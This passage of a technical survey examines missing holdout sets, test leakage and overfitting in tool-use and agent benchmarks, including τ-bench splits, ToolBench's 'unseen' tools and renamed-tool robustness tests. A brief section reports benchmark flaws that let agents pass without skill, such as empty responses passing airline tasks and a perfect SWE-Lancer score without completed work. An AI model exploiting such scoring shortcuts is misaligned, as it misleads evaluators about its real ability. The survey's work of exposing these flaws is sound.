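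The split leaves a small test set. Each airline test task accounts for five points. At a success rate of 50%, a score from a single run on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points, compared with 7 for all 50. Wang, Lu and colleagues report that their method beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, by 5.0 points on airline tasks and 3.3 on retail tasks, which is equivalent to one more airline task and a little over one more retail task. Both methods were tested on the same tasks, so the difference between them is less noisy than either score alone, but 20 tasks are still too few to show much about how the gain would carry over to other airline customers.

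The split also has no validation set, so a team that wants to choose between training settings has to either set aside some of the 30 training tasks or choose by test score.

The repository's instructions also leave a gap for people who change a scaffold but do not train a model. The repository treats this work as evaluation, so its instructions point them to base. If they run base after each prompt change, they tune on the same 50 tasks that they report. They could avoid this by developing on the training split and running the test split once at the end. They could still report a base score for comparison with older results, as long as they disclosed that its tasks include the ones they tuned on.

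Scores from different versions of a benchmark are also hard to compare. τ³-bench, released on March 18, 2026, contains more than 75 corrections to tasks. When the maintainers reran some models on the corrected airline tasks, scores rose by roughly 14 to 20 points, according to a wiki article on the benchmark. That increase is several times the gain from *SENTINEL*, so comparing a new agent's score on the corrected tasks with a rival's score on the old ones gives little evidence of which agent is better.

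τ³-bench also introduced a banking desk with 97 tasks and 698 policy documents, this time without a training and test split. Teams that train on it have to make their own. Wang, Lu and colleagues raised one model's pass rate there from 25.0% to 60.8%, and they did not use test tasks to generate training tasks. They also fixed defects in the scoring. Their before-and-after comparison is unaffected if both figures come from the same test tasks and scoring rules, but neither figure is directly comparable with another team's score on all 97 tasks.

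### Splits in other current benchmarks

The following table compares the τ-bench family with three other benchmarks. "None" means that the benchmark provides no separate tasks for training or tuning.

| Benchmark | Tasks for training or tuning | Tasks for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | Separate set | 115 |
| τ-bench, airline | None | 50 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 74 | 40 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 30 | 20 |
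| τ³-bench, banking | None | 97 |
| τ^τ-bench | None | 53 released, 53 more to stay private |
| AppWorld | 90 | 168 normal, 417 challenge |
| GAIA | Separate set | 300 |
| KramaBench | None | 104 |

The figures for AppWorld and KramaBench come from *EMMA* (2026), which tests a memory system for teams of agents. *EMMA* uses AppWorld's own split unchanged. KramaBench has no split, so *EMMA* creates one by sorting the tasks in each domain by difficulty and identifier and assigning every fifth one to training, which gives 28 training and 76 evaluation tasks. The software checks a fingerprint of the split and will not run if the tasks have changed. The fixed rule prevents the researchers from picking a convenient split after seeing results, but another team might choose a different rule and get scores that are not comparable.

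In the τ-bench family, the splits separate tasks but not tools. By the survey's standard, this would be enough for a distribution-specific benchmark, but Kapoor and colleagues considered τ-bench domain-general, and it would not be enough for that. *Trajectory2Gym* reports the same limitation in the 1,718 examples it uses from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The training and evaluation examples are separate, but both may contain closely related uses of tools.

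The answers for τ-bench and its direct successors are also public. Anyone can download the task files, which contain the customer's hidden instruction and the correct database changes. The test split therefore relies on developers choosing not to look at those files, and it cannot keep them out of a model's training data.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, has stronger protection. It requires an AI system to build a complete customer-service agent from a company's records, then scores that agent on conversations with simulated customers. The builder has no internet access and does not see the test conversations, so it has to write its own test cases. The public release has 53 building tasks, and the developers wrote another 53 that they intend to keep private.

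They also rewrote the airline and retail desks with new brand names and changed every policy value, such as fees and time limits, because a model could recall the original values from its training data instead of finding them in the records. They left telecom and banking unchanged after observing far less memorization there.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A benchmark with a proper split can still reward an agent for the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues looked for such faults with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they compiled from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of errors and their own experience. The checklist has three parts. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the scoring marks a run as successful if and only if the agent has completed the task. The third part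 covers what the benchmark's developers report.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting.

Some of the flaws let agents pass tasks without any skill, as with the agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. Other flaws inflated scores less. Weak tests overstated agents' ability to write correct code on KernelBench by 31 points, and loose matching of answers added 5.2% to scores on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

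Several items on the checklist could catch such shortcuts before release. Developers should keep the correct answers where the agent cannot reach them, make sure that an agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer, and examine odd results in pilot runs. If agents succeed only on the hardest tasks, for example, a shortcut is a likely explanation. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development, it reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

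None of the ten checks on task validity covers whether developers had separate tasks for tuning, so the number of benchmarks with task-validity flaws, seven, doesn't show how many lack holdout sets. The checklist and the survey measure different weaknesses, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows what the reporting part of the checklist requires in practice. It presents a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods, and its appendix goes through the checklist. The developers release their code, data and scoring software, document the limitations, report how much scores vary between runs, and compare agents with simpler methods. They name the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. After pilot runs exposed shortcuts, they also isolated the agent from the held-out test set and had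 a separate agent compute the final score. The developers are assessing their own work, but readers can check most of these statements against the released material.

### From missing holdouts to inflated scores

If a benchmark has no holdout, developers can overfit to it, and its scores alone cannot rule out that they did. The benchmark's documents do not show whether overfitting happened. In the Kaggle study described earlier, even a small and heavily reused test set did not always lead to a large gap. If a team runs a public benchmark once, with a fixed scaffold, and reports the result whatever it is, the score is as reliable as the number of tasks allows, even without a holdout.

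A survey of benchmark documents can also give a benchmark too much credit. The τ²-bench documentation describes a held-out test split, so a new survey that recorded only whether a holdout exists would count this as an improvement. But the default command for evaluating an agent runs the base split, so many users may never use the test split.

Documents also go out of date. The journal version of the survey appeared in May 2025, a month before τ²-bench, and its entry for τ-bench predates the new splits. Whether the entry applies to a score from 2026 depends on which version and set of tasks produced that score.

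To show that a particular score is inflated, researchers need evidence about the system itself, such as its results on comparable new tasks or a record of how its developers chose it. They can use the survey to decide which benchmarks to examine first. A small public benchmark with no split and many competing teams is more prone to overfitting than a large one with hidden answers.

### Benchmarks for models used as shipped

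Developers of a benchmark without splits can reply that they never meant anyone to train on it. They want to know how well existing models work as shipped, with the same instructions and tools for each, so every task can serve as a test task. Setting some tasks aside for training would shrink the test set and make scores noisier, as with the airline split, and an honest comparison of finished models may not need the protection.

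This reply is right that a benchmark does not need a training set. If the developers keep all tasks private and run the models themselves, the whole benchmark is a holdout. But the survey was about whether benchmarks hold anything out, and a benchmark with public tasks and no split holds out nothing. In that case, the reply depends on two assumptions about how people use the benchmark.

Releasing a benchmark without a split assumes that nobody adjusts a system to the tasks. This is no longer true for τ-bench. *Trajectory2Gym* trained on the 50 airline tasks, and τ²-bench added splits because people wanted to train on its tasks. WebArena had no split either, and the agent at the top of its leaderboard in 2024 relied on rules written for specific tasks in the benchmark. Even people who never train a model have to write a prompt and choose settings, and without development tasks they can only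 try these on the test set. A handful of public practice tasks would solve this with little effort.

The second assumption is that a released model has not already been trained on the benchmark. τ^τ-bench replaced every policy value in the airline and retail desks out of concern about this. A user who downloads a model and runs it once may still get an inflated score, because the exposure happened during training. Setting aside some of the public tasks for development would not help in that case, since the model may have seen the rest as well. The test tasks have to be private or newer than the model's training data.

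## The ToolBench case: test tools called unseen that were in the training pool

ToolBench is a large public benchmark and training set for tool use. Its developers describe several of its test groups as tests on "unseen tools", so a survey that relied on documentation would count it as having a tool-level holdout. Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026), in *STUN-Bench*, checked this description against the public data and found that the pool of example requests used to train retrievers contains all the test queries. The pool also contains other labeled requests for every gold tool in two of the "unseen" groups. Training a retriever on the whole pool therefore exposes it to the tools described as unseen.

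### Where the requests and the test groups came from

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built ToolBench from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. They started with 10,853 tools and kept 3,451 after discarding unreliable ones. In ToolBench, a tool is a whole web service, and each of its functions is an API. The remaining tools have 16,464 APIs in total and fall into 49 categories, such as sports, finance and weather.

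Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write the requests. They gave it the documentation of a few APIs and three examples written by human experts, and asked for requests that these APIs could serve, with the relevant APIs listed for each. This produced nearly 200,000 labeled requests. About 87,000 need a single tool, and the rest combine several tools from one category or from one of the marketplace's narrower collections. Qin and colleagues trained a retriever on the labeled requests. They also had ChatGPT solve the requests by calling the real APIs, and used 126,486 of its solutions to train ToolLLaMA, a version of the language model LLaMA-2.

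They wanted to know whether ToolLLaMA could use a tool that a user had just added, with only the documentation to go by. They therefore defined three levels of testing:

- Instruction groups contain new requests for tools in the training data.
- Tool groups contain requests for new tools from categories in the training data.
- Category groups contain requests for new tools from new categories.

Single-tool requests have a group at each of the three levels. Requests that combine tools from one category have an instruction group and a category group, and requests that combine tools from one collection have only an instruction group. The six groups contain 1,100 test queries in total.

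Within months, researchers could no longer reproduce the published scores. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *StableToolBench* that only 44.4% of calls to ToolBench's APIs still succeeded, and that the judging model, GPT-3.5, could not reliably tell whether a task was solvable. They replaced the live services with stored responses and a language model that imitates the missing APIs, and switched to GPT-4 as judge. They also kept only the 765 queries that a panel of three language models considered solvable. These changes made scores more stable, but StableToolBench kept the six test groups, including the "unseen" ones, and did not change the training data.

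### All the test queries are in the pool

Chakraborty and colleagues searched ToolBench's public request files for each of the 765 queries, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and found every one along with its gold tools. A system that looked up each query in these files would always answer correctly.

The official code for preparing the retriever's training data can exclude test queries, but its documented example excludes only one list, the single-tool instruction group. This leaves 314 of the 765 test queries in the training data: 158 from the single-tool tool group, 153 from the single-tool category group and three duplicates from the instruction group. According to Guo and colleagues' counts, 158 and 153 are the full sizes of the tool and category groups, so the example leaves in every single-tool query meant to test new tools.

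The fall from 765 to 314 also makes the exclusion look more thorough than it is. The example uses only the single-tool request file, so the 291 multi-tool test queries would be missing even without the exclusion list. The list removes the other 160.

Chakraborty and colleagues built a filter to remove the test queries properly. After discarding junk entries, such as tools without a description, they had 3,180 tools, 729 test queries and 196,023 items in the pool. The filter removed 745 items that matched a test query exactly and 1,171 near copies. Near copies were requests whose cosine similarity to a test query was at least 0.95, where identical texts score 1.

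### Why removing the queries is not enough

One ToolBench request asks for colorful non-alcoholic cocktails for a family gathering, and its label is a tool called The Cocktail DB. Suppose this request is meant to test whether a retriever can find a new tool. A query-level exclusion removes the request and its near copies from the training data but leaves every other request with the same label, so the retriever can still learn that questions about drinks go to The Cocktail DB. A tool-level exclusion removes every request with that label, so the retriever has to find the tool from its description alone, as it would for a newly added tool.

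Chakraborty and colleagues' filter excludes individual queries. After filtering, the pool still held labeled requests for all 95 gold tools in the single-tool tool group and all 77 in the single-tool category group.

They showed how much these labels reveal by training a simple classifier on 25,000 labeled requests from the filtered pool. The classifier learns which words go with which tool, without using tool descriptions or a language model. It chose a correct tool for 81.7% of the 729 test queries, compared with 58.7% for the best system with a language model, and it led in every test group, including the "unseen" ones. It does well because ChatGPT wrote both the pool's requests and the test queries from the same tool descriptions, so requests for the same tool share much of their vocabulary.

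A classifier of this kind can only choose tools for which it has labeled examples, so it must score zero on new tools. Running one is an easy way to check for tool-level leakage. With a stricter filter that removed everything with a similarity of 0.90 or more, the classifier still scored 77.4%, so near copies of the test queries explain only a small part of its success.

### A split with 172 held-out tools

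STUN-Bench, short for "StableToolBench, Truly UNseen", holds out the 172 gold tools of the two single-tool groups. The label rule removed 20,289 items from the filtered pool because they had a held-out tool among their labels. The mention rule removed another 83,114 whose text or attached documentation named a held-out tool. This left 90,704 items, or 47% of the filtered pool.

The test queries stay the same but are split into two sets. The first has 309 queries whose gold tools are all held out. The second has the other 420, including 80 whose gold tools are a mix of held-out and familiar ones. The held-out tools' descriptions stay in the catalog. The word classifier scores zero on the first set, and the software checks this on each run.

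### How much the exposure raises a retriever's score

To measure the effect, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the same retriever, a general-purpose model called BGE, on different versions of the pool. They measured recall@5, the share of queries for which at least one gold tool is among the retriever's five candidates. As a control, they tested each trained retriever on a collection of 5,140 tools that does not derive from ToolBench.

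| Training data | Exact copies of test queries | Items labeled with held-out tools | Recall@5, held-out queries | Recall@5, independent tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole raw pool (196,023 items) | 745 | 21,377 | 0.962 | 0.218 |
| Sample of raw pool (90,704) | 353 | 9,870 | 0.944 | 0.218 |
| Sample of filtered pool (90,704) | 0 | about 9,480 | 0.930 | 0.221 |
| STUN-Bench pool (90,704) | 0 | 0 | 0.878 | 0.219 |

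Removing the test queries lowers the score by 1.4 points, and removing the held-out tools as well lowers it by another 5.2. These drops don't fully separate the effect of the queries from that of the tools, because the versions also differ in near copies and slightly in the number of training steps.

A more closely matched comparison removes these differences. Both retrievers trained on 87,599 items for 1,051 steps, after the stricter filter had removed near copies with a similarity of 0.90 or higher. Recall@5 on the held-out tools was 0.873 for the retriever without exposure to them and 0.929 for the one with exposure, a gap of 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2). Exposure cut the share of queries with no gold tool among the candidates from 12.7% to 7.1%. On the independent tools, the two retrievers were only half a point apart (0.219 and 0.224), although recall there is low for every retriever.

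The higher score is misleading only if someone reports it as a result on unseen tools. In that case it is benchmark overfitting, because the gain does not carry over to tools outside the training pool. The gain is real for a company that uses exactly these 172 tools, because the exposed retriever had not seen the test queries and still handled new requests for familiar tools better.

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained ToolBench's own retriever with its original recipe. With the released training data, its recall@5 was 0.696 on the single-tool tool group and 0.777 on the category group. When they removed the training items for the held-out tools, recall fell to 0.330 and 0.307. Recall on the instruction group did not fall (0.721 before, 0.739 after). Training on a random sample of the original data, about the same size as the reduced set, gave 0.705 on the tool group and 0.827 on the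 category group, so the smaller amount of training data does not explain the drop.

This drop is far larger than 5.6 points, probably for two reasons. First, the released data contain the test queries of both groups, and removing the items for the held-out tools also removes these queries, so the comparison measures both kinds of leakage together. Second, BGE can match requests to descriptions without any training on tools (its recall@5 on the held-out queries is 0.764), while ToolBench's retriever starts from BERT, an older language model, and has to learn most of this matching from the pool.

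The retraining did not reproduce the retriever that Qin and colleagues released, which scores 0.953 on the tool group, 0.982 on the category group and 0.981 on the instruction group. Chakraborty and colleagues did not find out why. Their result shows that the training recipe depends heavily on exposure to the test tools, but not how much the released retriever's scores would drop without that exposure.

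### Earlier work that removed the test tools

Two teams had already excluded whole tools from training. Zheng, Li and colleagues (*ToolRerank*, 2024) removed tools and categories from ToolBench's training data so that three of the six test groups really contained new tools. A retriever trained on the remaining data found on average 86.3% of the correct APIs within its top five results for the groups with familiar tools, but 64.0% for the groups with new tools.

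The queries for new tools don't appear to be harder than those for familiar tools. In Zheng and colleagues' results, BM25, a word-matching method that needs no training, found 51.7% of the correct APIs in the groups with new tools and 42.7% in the groups with familiar ones.

Their results also show that exposure can lead a developer to choose the wrong design. They added a reranker, a slower model that re-sorts the retriever's best candidates, and varied how many candidates it received.

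| Candidates given to the reranker | Recall@5, familiar tools | Recall@5, new tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.9% | 69.6% |
| 30 | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| 50 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

The retriever usually ranks the correct API among its first ten candidates for familiar tools, but often ranks it lower for new ones. For familiar tools, more than ten candidates only add distractions. A developer who tuned the number of candidates on test tools that were in the training data would choose ten and lose about five points on new tools. Zheng and colleagues' method uses a different cutoff for each kind of tool.

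Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *LoSemB* that researchers must remove both the tools and their requests from the training data to test retrieval of unseen tools. They held out a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the test tools. On ToolBench requests that combine tools from a collection, a trained retriever's accuracy fell by 4.6%, 13.8% and 21.7% of its original value, respectively.

The holdout also changed the ranking of the methods. On requests that combine tools from one category, three trained baselines scored 56.4%, 54.0% and 53.8% when all tools had been seen in training. With 30% of the tools held out, the first two fell to 44.7% and 44.4%, while the third, which uses a reranker, fell only to 50.2% and took the lead. All three still beat the 30.7% scored by the best method not trained on tool requests, so training a retriever on some tools does help it with others.

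Zhuang and colleagues' own method lost only two points in the same test, from 66.4% to 64.4%. But it places an unseen tool among the known ones by using a request already associated with that tool, and STUN-Bench's label rule would count such a request as exposure. The small loss is therefore evidence about tools with at least one known use, but little evidence about tools that have only a description.

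### A conclusion that the new split reverses

Chakraborty and colleagues built STUN-Bench to test whether adding past requests to a tool search index helps or harms tools that nobody has used yet. Several companies that use the same catalog of tools could pool their records of which tool handled which request. They could then add these requests to the index next to the tool descriptions, so that a new request can match either.

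The experiment simulated five companies with 5,000 requests each. For every request, a general-purpose retriever, Jina-v2, picked five candidate tools, and the language model Llama-3.1-8B chose one of them. The table gives the share of requests for which Llama chose a gold tool, meaning one labeled as correct for that request.

| Source of the shared requests | Test queries | Descriptions only | With shared requests |
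|---|---|---|---|
| Pool filtered at 0.95 | All 729 | 0.528 | 0.587 |
| Pool filtered at 0.90 (one run) | All 729 | 0.528 | 0.480 |
| STUN-Bench pool | All 729 | 0.528 | 0.422 |
| STUN-Bench pool | 309 held-out | 0.534 | 0.278 |
| STUN-Bench pool | 420 others | 0.524 | 0.528 |

On STUN-Bench, sharing lowers the score by more than ten points. The whole loss comes from the held-out tools, where accuracy drops by almost half. A team that had used the 0.95 filter to remove the test queries would have reported a gain of six points from sharing.

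This happens because past requests resemble a new request more closely than a tool description does. If someone asks about smog in Delhi, hundreds of stored weather questions may rank above the description of a new air-quality tool, which then never reaches the language model. When the index included shared requests, the five candidates included a held-out gold tool for 33% of the held-out queries, compared with 69% when the index contained only descriptions.

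The label rule exposes the problem. When Chakraborty and colleagues applied only that rule, the figure was 32%, almost the same as with both rules. When they applied only the mention rule, which removes every item that names a test tool, the figure was 78%, because the pool still held labeled requests for the tools under test. Using the mention rule alone would therefore have hidden the loss completely.

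Part of the reversal comes from the stricter query filter, which removes the advantage of sharing even though every test tool still has labeled requests in the pool (second row). After the 0.95 filter, 319 of the 729 test queries still had a paraphrase in the pool with a similarity of at least 0.90, and the apparent gain depended on such paraphrases. With the stricter filter, a simpler way of pooling the same requests, which Chakraborty and colleagues ran three times, matched descriptions (0.532). More careful query-level exclusion would have been enough to prevent the false claim of a benefit, but it would not have revealed that sharing halves accuracy on new tools.

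The size of the loss also depends on the retriever. With the BGE retriever trained on the STUN-Bench pool, accuracy on held-out queries fell only from 0.687 to 0.665, a difference that chance could explain. The result therefore raises more concern about general-purpose retrievers than about sharing itself.

A related experiment suggests that the problem is not limited to ToolBench. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (Chakraborty, 2026) used the same 172 tools and two other catalogs. In TOUCAN, which does not come from ToolBench, adding past requests to the index lowered recall@5 for unused tools from 0.486 to 0.203. In the third catalog, the loss was under two points, possibly because few of its tools had past requests to add. The two papers share an author and much of their method, so this is not an independent replication.

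### What published methods say about exclusion

Chakraborty and colleagues searched for published methods that learn from ToolBench data and report results on its test groups, and found sixteen. Two of the papers report removing the test queries from the training data, and two others, *ToolRerank* and *LoSemB*, report removing the test tools. Some of the other twelve use their own splits or existing ones, and most do not mention exclusion, though the researchers may have removed test queries without reporting it.

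The code for Tool-MVR, a system from 2025, drops training examples whose identifier appears in any of the six test files. This is more thorough than the official example, but the code has no step that removes the test tools. Tool-MVR's reported scores on the "unseen" single-tool groups, 86.7 and 83.0, are about as high as its 83.4 on the instruction group. It may handle new tools as well as familiar ones, or the tools may not have been new to it. The public release includes only three examples from each training set, so outsiders cannot tell which.

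The overlap has also spread to other datasets. ToolRet-train, a collection of 208,826 pairs for training tool retrievers, draws partly on ToolBench and contains 532 of the 729 test queries word for word. A developer who trains on it therefore has nearly three quarters of the test queries in the training data, even if they have never downloaded ToolBench.

Papers have also continued to call the groups "unseen". *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025) presents the single-tool tool group as a test on tools that the model "has never encountered before", which may be accurate because the model's training used only a small number of tools. Chakraborty's October 2026 paper on past requests still says the two groups use tools that ToolBench keeps out of its training data, although the paper's own experiments removed the affected items. A test group's label cannot establish that its tools are unseen, because that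 depends on what each system learned from.

### How far the audit reaches

The audit's most reliable findings are its counts of matching queries and labels, because anyone can repeat them on the public files. Their consequences for published results are much less certain. Chakraborty and colleagues do not show that any published ranking is wrong. If all the retrievers in a comparison had the same exposure, removing it might not change their order, although Zhuang and colleagues found that it can.

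The audit also does not cover the main ToolLLaMA experiment, in which Qin and colleagues gave each model the correct APIs for every request and so did not use the retriever. ToolLLaMA passed 57.0% of the single-tool requests in the instruction group, 61.0% in the tool group and 62.0% in the category group, and they concluded that it generalizes well to new APIs. Its training data came from the same collection of requests, but Qin and colleagues released those requests already divided into training and evaluation files. The published code does not show how they made that division, so their conclusion about new APIs is unconfirmed.

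STUN-Bench controls what a retriever learns from the pool, but not what was in its base model's training data. ToolBench has been public since 2023, and documentation for its web services may have been online for longer, so that data may cover some of the 172 tools. The difference between 0.873 and 0.929 does not depend on this, because both retrievers started from the same base model. But 0.873 could be too high as an estimate for a tool that did not exist when the base model was trained.

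The gold labels are another weakness. Two outside annotators checked 50 of the 309 held-out queries. In one case the gold tool could not serve the request, and in 23 the label was incomplete because the gold tool covered only part of the request or another tool in the catalog served it at least as well. *Quality Matters* (2024) used automated checks and found that over 33% of ToolBench's training examples had faults in the parameters passed to the APIs.

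With labels like these, a system can lose points for choosing a good tool, so the absolute scores are probably too low. The comparisons are more robust because every system is scored against the same labels. When Chakraborty and colleagues dropped all 24 flawed queries, the loss from shared requests changed only from 25.6 to 24.8 points. They have not checked the other 259 held-out queries.

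## Controlled tests with renamed, changed and new tools

Chakraborty and colleagues measured exposure by training retrievers with and without the test tools. This method requires the training data, which many developers do not publish. Researchers who have only the finished model can change the tools instead. They keep the task and its correct result, change something that a competent tool user should be able to handle, and measure how far the score falls. In τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, they could rename `book_reservation` to `tool_7f3a` and leave its description alone. The customer, Mia Li, would still need the same flights, and an agent that reads the description could still book them. Researchers could also reword the description, rename a parameter or return the output in another format.

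A lower score does not prove overfitting, because a meaningless name may confuse even a model that has never seen the original tool. Researchers therefore need a control, and the obvious one is the same model before training. Suppose the change lowers the untrained model's score from 30% to 24% and the trained model's from 80% to 64%. Both keep 80% of their accuracy, so the change harms models in general. If the trained model's score falls to 48% instead, it keeps only 60% of its accuracy, and some of what it learned probably depended on the detail that changed.

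### Twelve tools on a simulated map service

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They built a simulated map service for Beijing with twelve tools, and replaced the names and phone numbers of places with random strings so that no model could answer from memory. To find the location for a phone number, an agent calls `caller_id_lookup` to get the name of the place and then `search_map_coordinates` to get its coordinates. Tasks take one to six such steps.

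They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 tasks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained for 800 steps to imitate correct transcripts. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the tasks for 280 steps and received a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for the correct format. The 880 test tasks concern other places but use the same twelve tools, so the original test holds out tasks but not tools.

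Lv and colleagues then changed one tool at a time. In one test, they replaced its name with a meaningless identifier such as `Tool_c3d8` and left the description unchanged. In another, they kept the familiar name but changed the description to a different function, and gave the original function to a tool with a new name. For example, `calculate_distance_by_coords` returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, and the agent had to use `calculate_separation_via_positions` instead. The table averages the results for three tools.

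| Model | Accuracy, original tools | Kept with meaningless name | Kept when old name has new function | Calls to the old tool in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 76% | 71% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 200 steps | 65.6% | 74% | 53% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 400 steps | 80.8% | 72% | 58% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 600 steps | 81.6% | 77% | 60% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 800 steps | 82.3% | 79% | 61% | 17.7% |
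| Reinforcement, 40 steps | 54.0% | 98% | 89% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement, 80 steps | 73.6% | 88% | 86% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement, 160 steps | 81.8% | 91% | 81% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement, 280 steps | 91.4% | 94% | 75% | 3.8% |

The test with meaningless names gives little evidence that fine-tuning caused overfitting. At the end of training, these names reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 82% to 65%, a loss of about a fifth, but the untrained model lost about a quarter. Without that comparison, the fine-tuned model's drop would have looked like memorization. Reinforcement learning made the model less sensitive to names than it had been before training.

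The second test does suggest that the fine-tuned model memorized tool names. It kept less of its accuracy than the untrained model and called the old tool almost five times as often. These calls are more specific evidence than the drop in accuracy, because they show the model following a name despite the description in its prompt. After reinforcement learning, the model called the old tool no more often than the untrained model did.

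An even smaller change, from `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, produced the clearest contrast. The untrained model and the final reinforcement-learning model both kept over 99% of their accuracy, while the fine-tuned model kept 81% and its share of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17%. With `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, the fine-tuned model kept 95%. It probably reverts to the memorized name more easily when the new one looks almost the same. However, this happened with only one of the three tools.

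Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues. But in their figures for fine-tuning, robustness is lowest at 200 or 400 steps and then partly recovers. The reinforcement learning results fit their description better in the test with the new function, where the model kept 89% of its accuracy at first and 75% at the end.

Renaming is also a narrow test, because a model can memorize more than names. The next table compares the untrained model with the final version from each kind of training across a wider range of changes.

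| Change | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword for parameters renamed | 109% | 99% | 101% |
| Output in a looser text format | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| New discount rule in a price tool's description | 100% | 88% | 101% |
| Same structure moved to medical registration | 91% | 72% | 96% |
| Order in which tools depend on each other reversed | 69% | 48% | 48% |

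The last row shows a weakness in the reinforcement-learning model that did not appear in the renaming tests. In training, the agent had to find a place's coordinates before it could find the phone number. Lv and colleagues reversed such dependencies and described the new order in the documentation, but both trained models often followed the old order. After 400 steps, the fine-tuned model solved 13.4% of these tasks, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. On the original tools, the fine-tuned model had scored more than 50 points higher than the untrained one.

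The untrained model is an imperfect control because it solved only 29% of the original tasks. If those were mostly short tasks, fewer of them would involve the changed tool, and the model would look more robust than it is. This could explain part of the gap in the last row, but not why fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning in the naming tests, since the reinforcement-learning model had the higher original score and still kept more of it.

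The experiment used one base model and one artificial service. Lv and colleagues also replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service, retrained both models and found the same trends. It is still unknown whether the results hold for larger models.

As a remedy, Lv and colleagues also altered 30% of the fine-tuning examples, for instance by rewording tool names and descriptions or adding unexpected errors and tasks with no solution. For the adult-price tool in the test with the new function, the final model then lost 4% of its accuracy instead of 50%. They generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test, but the kinds of change largely match. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice for this robustness test. Measuring how general the improvement is would require testing the model on a kind of change absent from the new training examples.

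### Drops in models that had not trained on the tools

Changing a tool can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never trained on that tool. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used 16 tools of their own, sampled from a set of 40, to test seven finished models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each task requires a single tool call with known arguments and a known result, and software scores it. The benchmark includes 14 kinds of change at three strengths. The lightest renaming replaces a name such as `get_weather` with a readable alias, and stronger renamings use names that look like internal codes.

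| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.9% |
| Tool renamed | 93.0% |
| Description made more abstract | 92.7% |
| User's request made indirect, incomplete or confusing | 77.3% |
| Failures and unclear feedback while the tool runs | 68.8% |
| Tool output altered | 45.5% |

Renaming the tools lowered scores by about five points. The models could not have been trained on this benchmark's tools before its release, so the loss is a rough estimate of how much a new name can lower scores without overfitting. The estimate is rough because common names like `get_weather` probably appear in many models' training data. GPT-5.4 mini completed 21 of 30 tasks with the changed names and all 30 when Zheng, Wu and Chang added clear aliases next to them, so the changed names had caused the failures on those tasks.

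The much larger drop for altered outputs is harder to interpret, because some tasks may no longer have been solvable. The hardest alterations removed evidence from the output, and models succeeded on an average of 14.2% of these. A human annotator checked 60 of them and judged the correct answer at least partly recoverable in every light case, 70% of medium cases and 35% of heavy ones. A competent tool user would therefore have failed most of the heavy cases too. Zheng, Wu and Chang conclude that impossible tasks do not fully explain the failures. This is fair for the light version, but the overall figure of 45.5% reflects both model weakness and missing information.

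*ToolRobustBench* does not compare trained and untrained versions of a model, so it cannot show whether any of these drops come from overfitting. It also shows that, for a robustness score, people need to check whether the changed task still has an answer.

### Retrievers that store tools in their weights

Changing the requests but not the tools can reveal a different kind of overfitting. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) studied retrievers that have no separate index to search. In one method, ToolGen, each tool gets its own new token (a unit of the model's vocabulary), and the model retrieves a tool by producing its token. Training first links each tool's description to its token, then links example requests to the tokens. The study covered 46,980 tools from the ToolBench catalog (counting each function as a tool) and about 195,000 requests.

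ToolBench's requests are long and detailed. In practice, someone who wants non-alcoholic cocktails for a family party might type only "mocktail ideas". Hathidara and colleagues used a language model to write 500 such short requests for tools in the same catalog. Three people checked a sample of 100 and largely agreed on which tools fit each request. The table gives recall@50, which counts the top 50 candidates instead of the top five. The first row covers eight versions of the method, all built on Gemma 3 4B.

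| Retriever | ToolBench's single-tool requests | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools stored in weights | 90–96% | 27–44% |
| OpenAI's general text-embedding model | 47.0% | 55.6% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 27.8% | 32.4% |

The two retrievers in the last two rows are controls, since neither had trained on ToolBench requests. Both did better on the short requests, so short requests are not harder in general, and the trained retrievers' drop of 50 to 64 points is strong evidence that they overfit to ToolBench's style. The trained retrievers may also owe some of their original score to having seen the test requests in training, since the training data is about as large as the pool in which Chakraborty and colleagues found every test query.

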